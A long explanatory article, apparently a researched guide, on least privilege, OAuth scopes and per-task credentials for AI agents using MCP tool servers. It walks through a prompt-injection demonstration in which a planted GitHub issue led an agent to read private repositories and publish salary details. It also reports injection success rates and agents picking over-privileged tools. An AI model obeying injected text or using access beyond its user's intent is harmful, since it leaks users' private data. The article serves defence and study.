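# Least Privilege and Scoped Credentials for AI Agents and MCP Tool Servers

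## What a broad token lets an injected instruction do

Least privilege, applied to AI agents, means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls. For example, it might request a software project's open bug reports, read the reply, and use it to decide what to request next. The services behind these tools, such as code hosts, mailboxes, and company databases, require a credential. Anyone who manages to steer the agent can do whatever that credential allows.

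Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. An application such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop contains MCP clients, each of which connects to one server and sends it tool calls to carry out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count of MCP servers in the tens of thousands.

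A server that works with an outside service usually holds an access token, a string that lets anyone who presents it use the service within set permissions. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as `files:read`. GitHub, a code-hosting site, lets users manually create tokens called personal access tokens. A classic token gives access to every repository (the store for a single project) that its owner can access. The owner can limit a fine-grained token to specific repositories.

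Two older ideas from computer security describe what can go wrong here. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. In 1988 Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. His example was a compiler with permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

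Agents are prone to the confused deputy problem because a language model receives its user's request and the material it works on as one run of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in content the agent will read so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

### The GitHub demonstration

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs turned an agent against its own user. Their demonstration account had one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones that held personal projects and sensitive information about the account's owner. The owner ran Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus and had connected it to GitHub's official MCP server, with access to both the public and private repositories.

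Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, which is a bug report or request, on a public repository. The attacker opened one on the Pacman game. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a note on the demonstration by the developer Simon Willison, reproduces its text. The issue complains that the project's author deserves wider recognition, then lists remedies: read the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories, add a chapter about the author to the public README, and add a list of every other repository the user is working on. It also includes the line "The author does not care about privacy!" The text contains nothing technical, and the attacker did not need to know the names of the private repositories, or even whether any existed, because it asked for all the repositories and left the agent to find them.

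The owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, reconstructs what followed tool by tool:

1. The agent called `list_issues`, which returned the planted issue along with the genuine ones.
2. Following the planted text, it called `list_repositories` and obtained every repository within the token's reach.
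3. It called `get_file_contents` on the README of each, including a private one. The private text now sat in the model's context, the working text from which it composes its next step.
4. It called `create_or_update_file` to write what it had found into the README of the public repository.

Invariant Labs describe the outcome as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for the owner's approval. The leak didn't depend on that approval, because anyone can read a pull request on a public repository as soon as it exists. This one contained the names of private repositories, including Jupiter Star, as well as the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

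Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the sequence at the second or third step. But Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that people tire of confirming, and that a prompt protects only a user who checks every detail of the action. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that a malicious request would reach someone in the habit of approving, though the figure doesn't measure error, since most of those requests may well have deserved approval.

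### Why a patch to the server would not settle it

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner said they found no flaw in the code of GitHub's server. Tool poisoning, an earlier kind of attack, requires the attacker to compromise a tool. In this attack, every tool was trustworthy and returned accurate results, and the token permitted every call. The harm came from the sequence of calls, which Invariant Labs named a toxic agent flow. A call prompted by the planted issue reaches the server in the same form, and with the same token, as a call prompted by the owner's request. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner therefore called the problem architectural and concluded that GitHub alone could not fix it with server-side patches.

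That conclusion is a little too strong. In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, one commenter observed that the token stays in the MCP server and never reaches the model, so the server could ask the user before any write to a public repository. DevClass reported a proposal to show agents only issues and comments from people with permission to change the code, and GitHub later added server-side restrictions. Such measures make the attack harder, but the server still can't tell whether a given call reflects what the user wants or what an attacker wants.

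The authors also argued that better-trained models would not remove the danger, since Claude 4 Opus, then new and highly regarded for safety, had followed a crude injection. Models have improved a great deal since May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, gives results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected because they worked across many models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. In the scenarios that involved tool use, the closest match to the GitHub case, no attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Other developers' models did much worse. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best of them and between 24% and 53% of the time against most.

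Tests that use a fixed set of attacks understate a model's vulnerability, because a real attacker can adapt. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that refines its injections. Against Fable 5.1 in coding environments, the stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the rate fell to 12.80%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. The attacker had unusual advantages, since Gray Swan had trained it on those same 40 scenarios and allowed it 200 attempts at each. Every success came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a cybersecurity filter had diverted about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed the injection in none. This is encouraging about Fable 5.1 but less reassuring for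 users, because the product diverts requests in the same way.

Results from elsewhere point the same way, with rates that vary widely by model and method:

- OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported them in August 2026, found that about 0.05% of direct attacks by the user succeeded, against 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that a tool had returned.
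- Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with 464 participants and 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models. Every model gave way at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models, many of them small or old, as agents with access to a command line. The mean success rate was 19.6%, and the range ran from 3.2% to 41.9%. Anyone who runs a small model to save money should look at these figures before those of the newest systems.

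Even the lowest of these rates is a problem, because planting an issue takes almost no effort. If a rate of 0.1% carried over to ordinary use, an attacker who planted the same text in a thousand repositories, each with an agent reading its issues, could expect about one success, and the token's permissions would determine what the attacker could do with it.

### How much the token allowed

Parkinson and colleagues quantify the gap between what such a token permits and what the task requires. A classic personal access token with the `repo` scope lets an agent use about 40 tools on GitHub's MCP server, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. An agent summarising one repository's open issues needs two read-only tools on that repository.

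The gap is wider than 40 tools against two, because the same tool can act on many repositories. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the set of operation-resource pairs that it can bring about. For a user with 25 repositories, 40 tools make roughly 1,000 such pairs, of which the summary needs two. The count is approximate because some tools do not act on a repository. In the demonstration, `list_issues` served the owner's request, and the other three kinds of call served only the attacker's.

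Excess access of this kind is common and predates agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis that classed 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows as over-privileged, and another that found accounts in companies' cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. A person or a fixed script with too much access mostly leaves the extra permissions unused. An agent is less certain to do the same, even without an attacker. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

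### The three abilities the attack needed

Which excess permissions a token grants matters more than how many. Willison identified three abilities that together make this kind of theft possible, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. He had worried that users would combine them by connecting several MCP servers to one agent. GitHub's server provided all three by itself, because it could read strangers' issues, read private repositories, and write where strangers can read.

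Removing any one of these would have blocked the attack. If the agent had never seen text from outsiders, it would not have read the instructions in the planted issue. With a token that could not read the private repositories, the agent might have obeyed the issue, but it could have published only what was already public. With read access alone, it would have read the salary into its context but had no way to send it out through GitHub. An agent with a web browser or a second MCP server might still have leaked it, because almost any contact with the outside world can carry data away.

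Which ability a user can remove depends on the task. The agent has to read outsiders' reports to look at the issues at all. It doesn't need to write anything to summarize them, but in Ntousakis's example the user asks it to address the issues as well as list them, which gives it good reason to write to the public repository. Neither version of the task requires the third ability, reading private repositories, so a token limited to the public repository would have protected the private data in both cases. A read-only token would have stopped the attack during the summary, but the agent could not have used it to make the repairs.

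This is also why reviewing tools one at a time can miss the danger. Reading an issue and reading one's own private file are each harmless alone. Parkinson and colleagues attribute the risk to the combination of capabilities an agent holds, and their design includes a published rule, the Agents Rule of Two, that forbids the full combination within one session. In their version, an agent that has read private data still counts as having read it after the permission lapses, because the text remains in its context.

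### Did the user simply grant too much?

Several programmers in *GitHub MCP exploited* doubted that the demonstration was an exploit, since the owner had given the agent a token with access to everything and the agent had used that access. One argued that creating a token for a whole account is itself dangerous, and that a fine-grained token for the one repository would have stopped the attack.

A fine-grained token with read access to that repository would have prevented the leak. Parkinson and colleagues agree on this, and Invariant Labs' own first recommendation is to limit agents to the repositories they need. The disagreement is about whether people can work that way. Invariant Labs wrote that token permissions "often impose rigid constraints that limit an agent's functionality". Beurer-Kellner added in the discussion that people want general agents without having to grant access one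 repository at a time, so they hand over broad tokens and trust the model.

He had a commercial interest in saying so, since his company offered software as an alternative. It checks an agent's calls as they happen and can, for instance, limit the agent to one repository per session. But commenters with no evident stake described the same difficulty. One imagined a user who looks at GitHub's 20 to 30 separate permissions, gives up, and creates a classic token that never expires. Another replied that this had happened to them. A third could not find a setting that allowed work on their own repositories while hiding those of the organisations they belonged to.

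Parkinson and colleagues show how quickly a narrow token becomes insufficient. After the summary of issues, the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A token that fits the first task fails at the second, and the quickest solution is to use the broad token again. Whether users keep to narrow access will depend largely on how easily an agent can start with little access and get more when a task needs it.

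## Requesting narrow OAuth scopes in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent start with little access and gain more when a task needs it. It does this through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to a service without sharing a password. Under the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP's *Authorization* specification, the MCP client requests access, the MCP server accepts or refuses the client's calls, and an authorization server asks the user for consent and issues access tokens.

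### From the first refusal to a second scope

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows an assistant whose user wants a board presentation from the company's file store. The file store is a remote MCP server that the assistant has never contacted. With the scope names from the specification's examples, the exchange runs like this:

1. The client calls the file store without a token. The server refuses with HTTP status 401, which means that the call requires authorization. Its reply names the scope the client needs, `files:read`, and the location of a metadata document.
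2. The client fetches that document, which lists the authorization servers that the file store trusts. It then fetches the chosen authorization server's own metadata to learn where to send its requests.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server and requests `files:read`. A parameter called `resource` names the file store as the place where the client will use the token. The client also sends a hash of a one-time secret, a technique known as PKCE.
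4. The user signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, repeating the `resource` parameter and revealing the secret. Someone who intercepted the code could not redeem it without the secret.
6. The client repeats its original call with the token. The file store checks the token's audience, meaning the one service that should accept it, and returns the presentation.

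Suppose the user then asks the agent to correct a figure in the presentation. The token covers only reading, so the server replies with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope`, and the required scope, `files:write`. The client then begins step-up authorization: it sends the user back to the authorization server, obtains a new token, and retries the request. The server should name every scope the operation needs in a single reply, so that the user doesn't have to consent several times for one action.

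The audience check depends partly on the authorization server. Clients must always send the `resource` parameter, but according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the parameter binds the token to its intended server only if the authorization server supports the feature. Either way, the MCP server must reject any token it cannot confirm was issued for it. This prevents a compromised service from reusing a token elsewhere, but it does not protect against a hijacked agent, because the agent sends the token to the server it was issued for.

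Much of MCP's authorization design is recent. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first version, of November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and the March 2025 revision introduced OAuth. The June 2025 revision moved the issuing of tokens from MCP servers to separate authorization servers and made the `resource` parameter mandatory (Parecki, 2025). The November 2025 revision added step-up, and its changelog lists "incremental scope consent" among the major changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

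### Advice on keeping scopes small

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends a first token that covers only low-risk discovery and reading. The server should request additional scopes only when the agent first attempts a privileged operation, and should log each increase. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* (Soormally) describes a server of this kind from the software company WunderGraph. One tool looks up employees and requires `employees:read`, while another changes an employee's recorded mood and requires `employees:write`, so an agent that only looks people up never gains the ability to alter a record.

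The guidance lists six common mistakes, four of which produce tokens that are broader than the task:

- publishing every possible scope in the server's metadata
- defining catch-all scopes such as `*` or `full-access`
- bundling unrelated permissions to avoid asking again later
- naming the full catalogue of scopes in every refusal

The fifth is to change what a scope permits without giving it a new version, so that a user's old consent covers permissions the user never saw. The sixth is to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient and skip the server's own checks. A token with `files:write` shows that its holder may write files in general, but the server still has to check whether this user may write to a particular file.

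The main reason to keep scopes small is the risk of token theft. Whoever steals a broad token can use unrelated tools at once, and revoking it interrupts everything that relied on it. The guidance also mentions that users abandon consent screens with too many items, which may be why it is less strict about later requests than about the first. For a 403 reply, it recommends naming the required scope along with related ones that "commonly work together", and it also permits a server to add scopes that the client may need soon. Whether this amounts to the third mistake on the list will depend on which scopes a developer considers related.

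### How broad access returns

Authorization is optional in MCP. Some servers are local programs that the AI application starts on the user's machine and communicates with over stdio (standard input and output). Under the specification, these servers should take credentials from their environment instead of using this procedure, which often means using a token that the user has pasted into a configuration file. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a server sits within the same trust boundary as the application, so the two have less reason to authenticate to each other. But the token still works at a remote service, and with no consent screen or `insufficient_scope` reply from the MCP server, its permissions are whatever the user chose when creating it.

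Remote servers that do follow the specification can also end up with broad tokens. If a server's 401 reply names no scope, the client requests every scope listed in the `scopes_supported` metadata field. According to the security guidance, a general-purpose client lacks the information to choose among an unfamiliar server's scopes, so it leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user. The field is meant to list only the minimum scopes needed for basic use. If a developer lists every scope, the rule produces the token described in the guidance's example attack, with `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` all granted at the start.

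The authorization server can correct for this, because OAuth lets it grant less than the client requested. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) describes one way to do this. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, previously let users approve or refuse a request only as a whole. Developers can now mark some scopes as optional, so a user can, for example, let an agent read the company's scripts but not change them. The application then has to check which scopes it received and switch off the features it cannot use. The default is still to grant the full request, so this helps only users who deselect a scope.

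Step-up authorization adds to the access an agent already has. When a client needs `files:write`, the specification recommends that it request its earlier scopes along with the new one. Soormally's tests show why. A client built on MCP's official TypeScript software started with `employees:read`, then requested only `employees:write` when it needed to write. The new token could no longer read. When the next read failed, the client requested `employees:read` alone and lost the ability to write. This cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser opened for consent each time.

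The specification at the time called for servers to prevent this by including the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally objected that servers would then have to track each client's scopes, and proposed that clients add them instead. The July 2026 revision adopted this approach, and Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it among six changes to authorization. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) connects the change to agents that work for long periods and need additional permissions as they work.

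No step in the procedure removes scopes. After the agent has corrected the presentation, its token can still write files, and there is no instruction for the client to return to `files:read`. The current draft on the Model Context Protocol site has the same rules. Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens, but expiry alone does not reduce access if the client holds a refresh token, because the client can use it to get a new access token without asking the user. OAuth lets a client request fewer scopes when it refreshes, but the MCP specification includes no instruction to do so. The union also includes scopes that the client requested but the user declined, so they can reappear on the next consent screen.

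A client could avoid both the loop and the build-up by keeping separate tokens for reading and writing. Support for even the basic procedure was patchy in early 2026. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 2026), a forum post from February, reports that the code editor Cursor displayed the error but offered no way to grant the missing scope, so the user had to log out and start again. The person who replied had trouble finding a server to test this on, because all the servers they used granted the full permissions of the user's account.

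### Whether users refuse

Step-up authorization gives the user a chance to stop an injected instruction. The specification lets a server determine the required scopes from the details of a call, so a GitHub server could request access to private repositories only when the agent tries to open one. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, a consent screen would have appeared after the agent read the planted issue and before it read the private README. An attentive owner might have questioned why summarizing public bug reports required access to private repositories.

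Most owners might not be attentive. The 93% approval rate for permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August and added an experiment that measured error directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

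Anthropic published these results to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The prompts also concerned single commands, whereas an OAuth consent screen appears less often and opens in a browser, so users may read it more closely. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, which supports this. If people pay more attention to rare and substantial questions, a server that asks for scopes too often will make its users review each request less carefully.

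Even a carefully considered approval reflects only what the user understood when giving it. Dissanayaka observes that OAuth records consent once, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined.

### Two tokens and a gap between them

Many MCP servers relay requests from a client to another service. A server for a note-taking service, for instance, receives calls authorized by the client's token and uses its own credential to call the service. The scopes on the client's token limit what the MCP server should accept, but they do not limit the server's own credential, which may be far broader. If the server does not check the client's token properly, a client with only read access could use the server to change notes.

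The simplest design would be to forward the client's token to the service. The specification forbids this practice, known as token passthrough, and the security guidance gives several reasons:

- A client could bypass controls such as rate limits, which may depend on the token's audience.
- The service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
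- Someone with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a proxy for taking data out.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token at the others.

The server must instead hold a separate token from the service's authorization server. It can get one through token exchange, an OAuth extension defined in RFC 8693. The MCP server sends the client's token to an authorization server to show whom it is acting for, and receives a new token that names the service as its audience and can carry fewer scopes. The client's token never reaches the service. This works only if the authorization server trusts the issuer of the client's token, which is most likely within one company. For an outside service, the MCP server usually runs a second OAuth procedure in which the user consents to its access to that service.

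An attacker can exploit that second consent. A proxy server typically uses the same identity with the outside service for every client, and after the user has consented once, a browser cookie may record the approval. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy, give their own address as the destination for the authorization code, and send the user a link. If the user opens it, the outside service recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the proxy sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the user's account. To prevent this, the specification requires the proxy to obtain the user's consent separately for each client before it contacts the outside service.

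### What servers do in practice

In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues measured how remote MCP servers handle authentication. They found 28,715 candidate addresses through two search engines that index internet-connected systems, then sent each an MCP greeting. Of the 7,973 that were live MCP servers, 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. The search would have missed servers on private networks.

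The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. These were not a random sample of the 2,428 servers with OAuth. The researchers kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client register itself automatically, because the others would have needed manual setup. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, 573 that they could not test, and 7 that behaved abnormally. The 573 included 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls, which may well be better secured than the rest.

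The selection matters because the most common flaw was in dynamic client registration. On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register a client with any return address, so an attacker who persuaded a user to approve a request would receive the authorization code. The 2026 specification has since deprecated dynamic client registration. Other flaws depend less on the selection. PKCE was missing or easy to weaken on 81 servers, and on 72 the consent page did not show where the code would go.

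The nine types of flaw in the study determine whether an attacker can obtain a token, and none concerns how broad the token's scopes are. Because scopes limit what an attacker can do with a token, narrow scopes are more valuable on servers with these flaws, although the study does not show how many servers offer them.

### A correct procedure and the GitHub attack

A server could avoid all of these flaws and still issue a token that permits the GitHub attack, because none of the scopes in GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* can be limited to a named repository. The alternatives to the broad `repo` scope are `public_repo`, which excludes private repositories, and a token with no scopes, which can read public information.

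These scopes would have been enough for the task in the demonstration. The owner wanted a summary of issues in a public repository, and a token without any scopes could have read them. But if the owner wants help with a private project, the agent needs `repo`, which also gives it access to the other private repositories. Because scopes accumulate, the agent may still hold `repo` the next time it reads issues from strangers. The planted issue would then work as before, even though the token has the right audience, nobody has forwarded it, and the owner has consented to it.

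GitHub's remote MCP server has supported step-up, requesting scopes on demand, since at least January 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Step-up can delay when an agent obtains `repo`, but it can't narrow that scope. According to Anthropic's documentation, the broad `repo` scope is still the default in a version of Claude Desktop with a built-in GitHub server. Anthropic advises administrators to combine it with a read-only setting or limits on individual tools rather than rely on the scope alone.

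GitHub recommends that developers build a GitHub App instead, which uses fine-grained permissions rather than scopes. An owner can install the app on selected repositories, so its access can be limited to a single repository, which GitHub's OAuth scopes don't allow. The built-in server in Claude Desktop accepts a GitHub App, but users must sign in more often because the app's user tokens expire after about eight hours.

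## Issuing a credential for a single task

A GitHub App can confine an agent to one repository, but an owner who installs it on every repository the agent might someday need ends up with another broad credential. A per-task credential is a short-lived token limited to the actions and resources of one task. Whoever runs the agent issues a new one each time, in four steps:

1. List the actions the task requires and the resources they act on. To summarise the Pacman game's bug reports, the agent has to read issues in that repository and do nothing else.
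2. Issue a token that permits only those actions on those resources.
3. Set the token to expire at about the time the task should end.
4. Revoke the token when the task is finished, even if it has time left.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) recommends a similar arrangement. The agent keeps one lasting identity, with a named human owner and a minimal baseline role. When a workflow needs more access, the agent receives a temporary role or a short-lived token, and it returns to the baseline when the workflow ends. Microsoft describes how access grows without this discipline. A team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than it intended, and nobody revisits the decision. The guidance also recommends separate roles for reading and writing, and regular practice at revoking access.

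The first step is the hardest to automate. Software can estimate what a task will need, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that such estimates can be too narrow or too broad. The last step, revoking the token, does not necessarily withdraw what the agent obtained with it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to launch a cloud machine. The same permitted call can return a machine with a narrow read-only role or one attached to a much more powerful identity. They propose quarantining any resource the agent acquires until a separate check has established what that resource can do. GitHub handles one case automatically by deleting any deploy key created with a personal access token when a user deletes that token.

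### Three ways to narrow access on GitHub

GitHub offers two kinds of token that support these steps, at least in part. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session instead restricts the agent's calls and leaves the token unchanged.

| | Fine-grained personal access token | GitHub App installation token | One repository per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Repositories and permissions | Repositories and permissions | Which repository the calls may name |
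| Who sets it up | The user, in a web form | A program, through GitHub's API | Whoever runs the proxy that checks calls |
| Lifetime | Days, or no expiry | One hour | One session |
| Main weakness | Remains valid between tasks | Broad unless the program asks for less | The token behind it remains broad |

When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, its example was a token that can read issues but not the contents of a repository, which is almost exactly what the summary needs. The difficulty is that a user has to make a token by hand for each task and remember to delete it afterward. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a user can have at most 50 of these tokens, and links that pre-fill the token form accept lifetimes from one day to 366 days, or no expiration. Fine-grained tokens can't yet be used to contribute to public repositories where the user is not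 a member, so an open-source contributor may still need a broad classic token.

An installation token suits per-task use better because a program can create it. The program authenticates as the app and sends GitHub lists of repositories and permissions. GitHub returns a token that expires after one hour and cannot exceed what the owner granted the app. If the program leaves out the lists, the token covers every repository and permission the installation has. A single API call revokes the token at the end of the task. Anyone with the app's signing key can request another token, so the agent must not have access to the key.

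The rule from Invariant Labs compares the calls within a session and raises a violation if two of them name different repositories. In the May 2025 demonstration, it would have stopped the agent when it moved from the Pacman issues to a private README, so the salary would have stayed private. The rule would probably not protect the names of private repositories, because a call that lists all of a user's repositories need not name any one of them. The agent could then write the list into the public repository without breaking the rule. A token limited to the Pacman repository would have hidden both the salary and the names from the agent.

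### Three tasks and what remains possible

The narrowest credential for an agent that summarises issues has the permission `issues: read` on the one repository. An injected instruction could still distort the summary, for instance by telling the agent to leave out a serious bug, but it could not change anything on GitHub or reach a private repository.

To fix a failing build, the agent needs `actions: read` to see the build's logs, `contents: write` to change the code, and `pull_requests: write` if it will propose the change for review. Following Microsoft's advice, the owner could issue a read-only token for the diagnosis and a second token for the repair. GitHub's template for this kind of work also includes `workflows: write`, which lets the agent edit the files that control automated builds. In the template's description, GitHub suggests removing this permission if the task doesn't require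 it.

The private repositories are still safe in this case, but the public one is not. An instruction hidden in an issue or a log could make the agent add malicious code to the game, and anyone who installed the game would then run that code. A token that allows the agent to edit a file allows harmful changes as well as good ones.

An agent that moves code from a private repository to a public one needs `contents: read` on the private repository and `contents: write` on the public one. A GitHub token applies the same permissions to every repository it covers, so a single token would also let the agent write to the private repository. Using a separate token for each repository avoids this.

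An injected instruction could still publish any file in that private repository, including passwords or unreleased work. The agent has to read the public project to fit the code into it, and strangers may have left text there. The credential can't block that reading, because fine-grained tokens always include read access to all public repositories. The task therefore requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and any token narrow enough to prevent the attack would also keep the agent from doing the task. Scoping does limit the loss to one private repository instead of all of them.

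### The same request under broad and narrow tokens

Comparing tokens by experiment is awkward because a language model may respond differently each time. If an agent with a broad token deletes a file and an agent with a narrow token doesn't, the second agent may have ignored the injected text. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoids this problem with a method called paired replay. The model reads the injected text and makes one request. The experimenter saves that request, resets the service to its earlier state, and submits the request unchanged under each kind of authorization.

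The experiment used 128 handwritten scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. For each one, the researcher wrote down which actions and resources the task allowed. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran each scenario ten times. Under a broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% (Qwen3 4B) to 37.8% (Llama 3.1 8B) of valid decisions. Under a scoped token, the figure was zero for every model. Two more elaborate versions, one that tied the token to its holder and one that used a separate policy program, also scored zero, so the test showed no extra benefit from them.

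The count of zero harmful requests follows almost directly from the experiment's design. Hagverdiyev counted a request as harmful if it fell outside the task's handwritten permissions and the service executed it. The scoped token allowed exactly those permissions, so a working server had to refuse every request that could have counted as harmful. Hagverdiyev acknowledges this and presents the experiment as a way to separate a model's bad decision from its consequences.

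The models chose 2,054 forbidden requests, of which 1,649 succeeded under the broad token. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, so the study did not credit those failures to the narrow token. The scoped tokens refused none of the requests that the task allowed. After a refusal, the models got one more decision, and none of those decisions led to harm. The proportion that continued safely ranged from about 54% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 4B, but "safely" meant only that the model made a permitted call or stopped calling tools. Nobody checked whether it finished the user's task.

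A smaller test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in simulated banks and offices. The benchmark flagged a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with scoped ones. This is weak evidence because the test covered only six selected tasks and one 3-billion-parameter model, which completed the user's task in only 5 of the broad runs and 6 of the scoped runs. In 9 of the broad runs and 7 of the scoped runs, the model never reached the injected text.

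Handwritten permissions also miss some harm. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice. The token allowed payments to that recipient but did not record how many the user wanted.

### Permitting "$100 to Bob"

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scopes of every size have this weakness. If a user asks for a transfer of $100 to Bob, a scope that permits transfers does not limit the agent to that transfer. A bank could define narrower scopes, such as transfers up to $500, but the agent could still send $499. Adding recipients, dates and amounts would multiply the number of scopes, and some values do not exist when the user gives consent. Rich Authorization Requests, an existing OAuth extension, can include exact values, but the user would then have to approve each call separately.

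Their alternative, PAuth, treats the user's request as the authorization. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a restricted form of program code. Ordinary software then extracts a slice, which is a formula for the call that the bank should expect. Chase's slice is a transfer to the user's Citi account, with the amount given as the Citi balance divided by four.
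3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed envelope, a record that ties the number to the query that produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4, and accepts the call because the amount and recipient match its slice.

If a hijacked agent requested $101, or tried to send $100 to someone else, Chase would ask the user first. The agent could not falsely claim a larger balance because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

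Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 adversarial calls that changed amounts or recipients, used the wrong tool, or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It also accepted all 100 tasks, but only after the vague ones were rewritten to include every detail. With the original wording, 71 went through without interruption. When PAuth blocks a call, the user sees a permission dialog, so the protection depends on the user's answer, and approval fatigue could weaken it.

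The design assumes that the user reviews each task carefully before signing it, that the interface shows the true text, and that communication is secure. It also assumes that each server reports its own data honestly and that the server's language model translates the task correctly. The four models tested made no translation errors, but the tasks were mostly clear and self-contained. The servers must see the text of the task, which may reveal more to a bank than an ordinary payment would.

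PAuth would suit two of the three GitHub tasks better than the third. A request to summarise the Pacman issues does not imply a call that reads a private README, so the attack would trigger a dialog. Copying a named file unchanged into the public repository could also work, since the server can check that the published text matches the private file. A build fix is much harder because the agent writes the new code, and PAuth treats anything a language model composes as a value the server cannot predict. The owner would therefore have to approve each change.

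### Temporary access and forbidden combinations

For tasks that nobody can specify so exactly, another approach is to restrict which abilities an agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

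An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Under this rule, the agent can summarise public issues with only the first property and fix the public build with the first and third. Moving private code requires all three. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a person may approve a dangerous action without reading it.

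Parkinson and colleagues combine the rule with temporary credentials in a proposal called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can lease more, up to a limit set by its owner. A separate program issues the credentials and withdraws them when the lease expires, whether or not the agent cooperates. The program also enforces a ceiling, a list of operations and combinations that the agent is never allowed, which includes Meta's combination of three.

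Leased access draws on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

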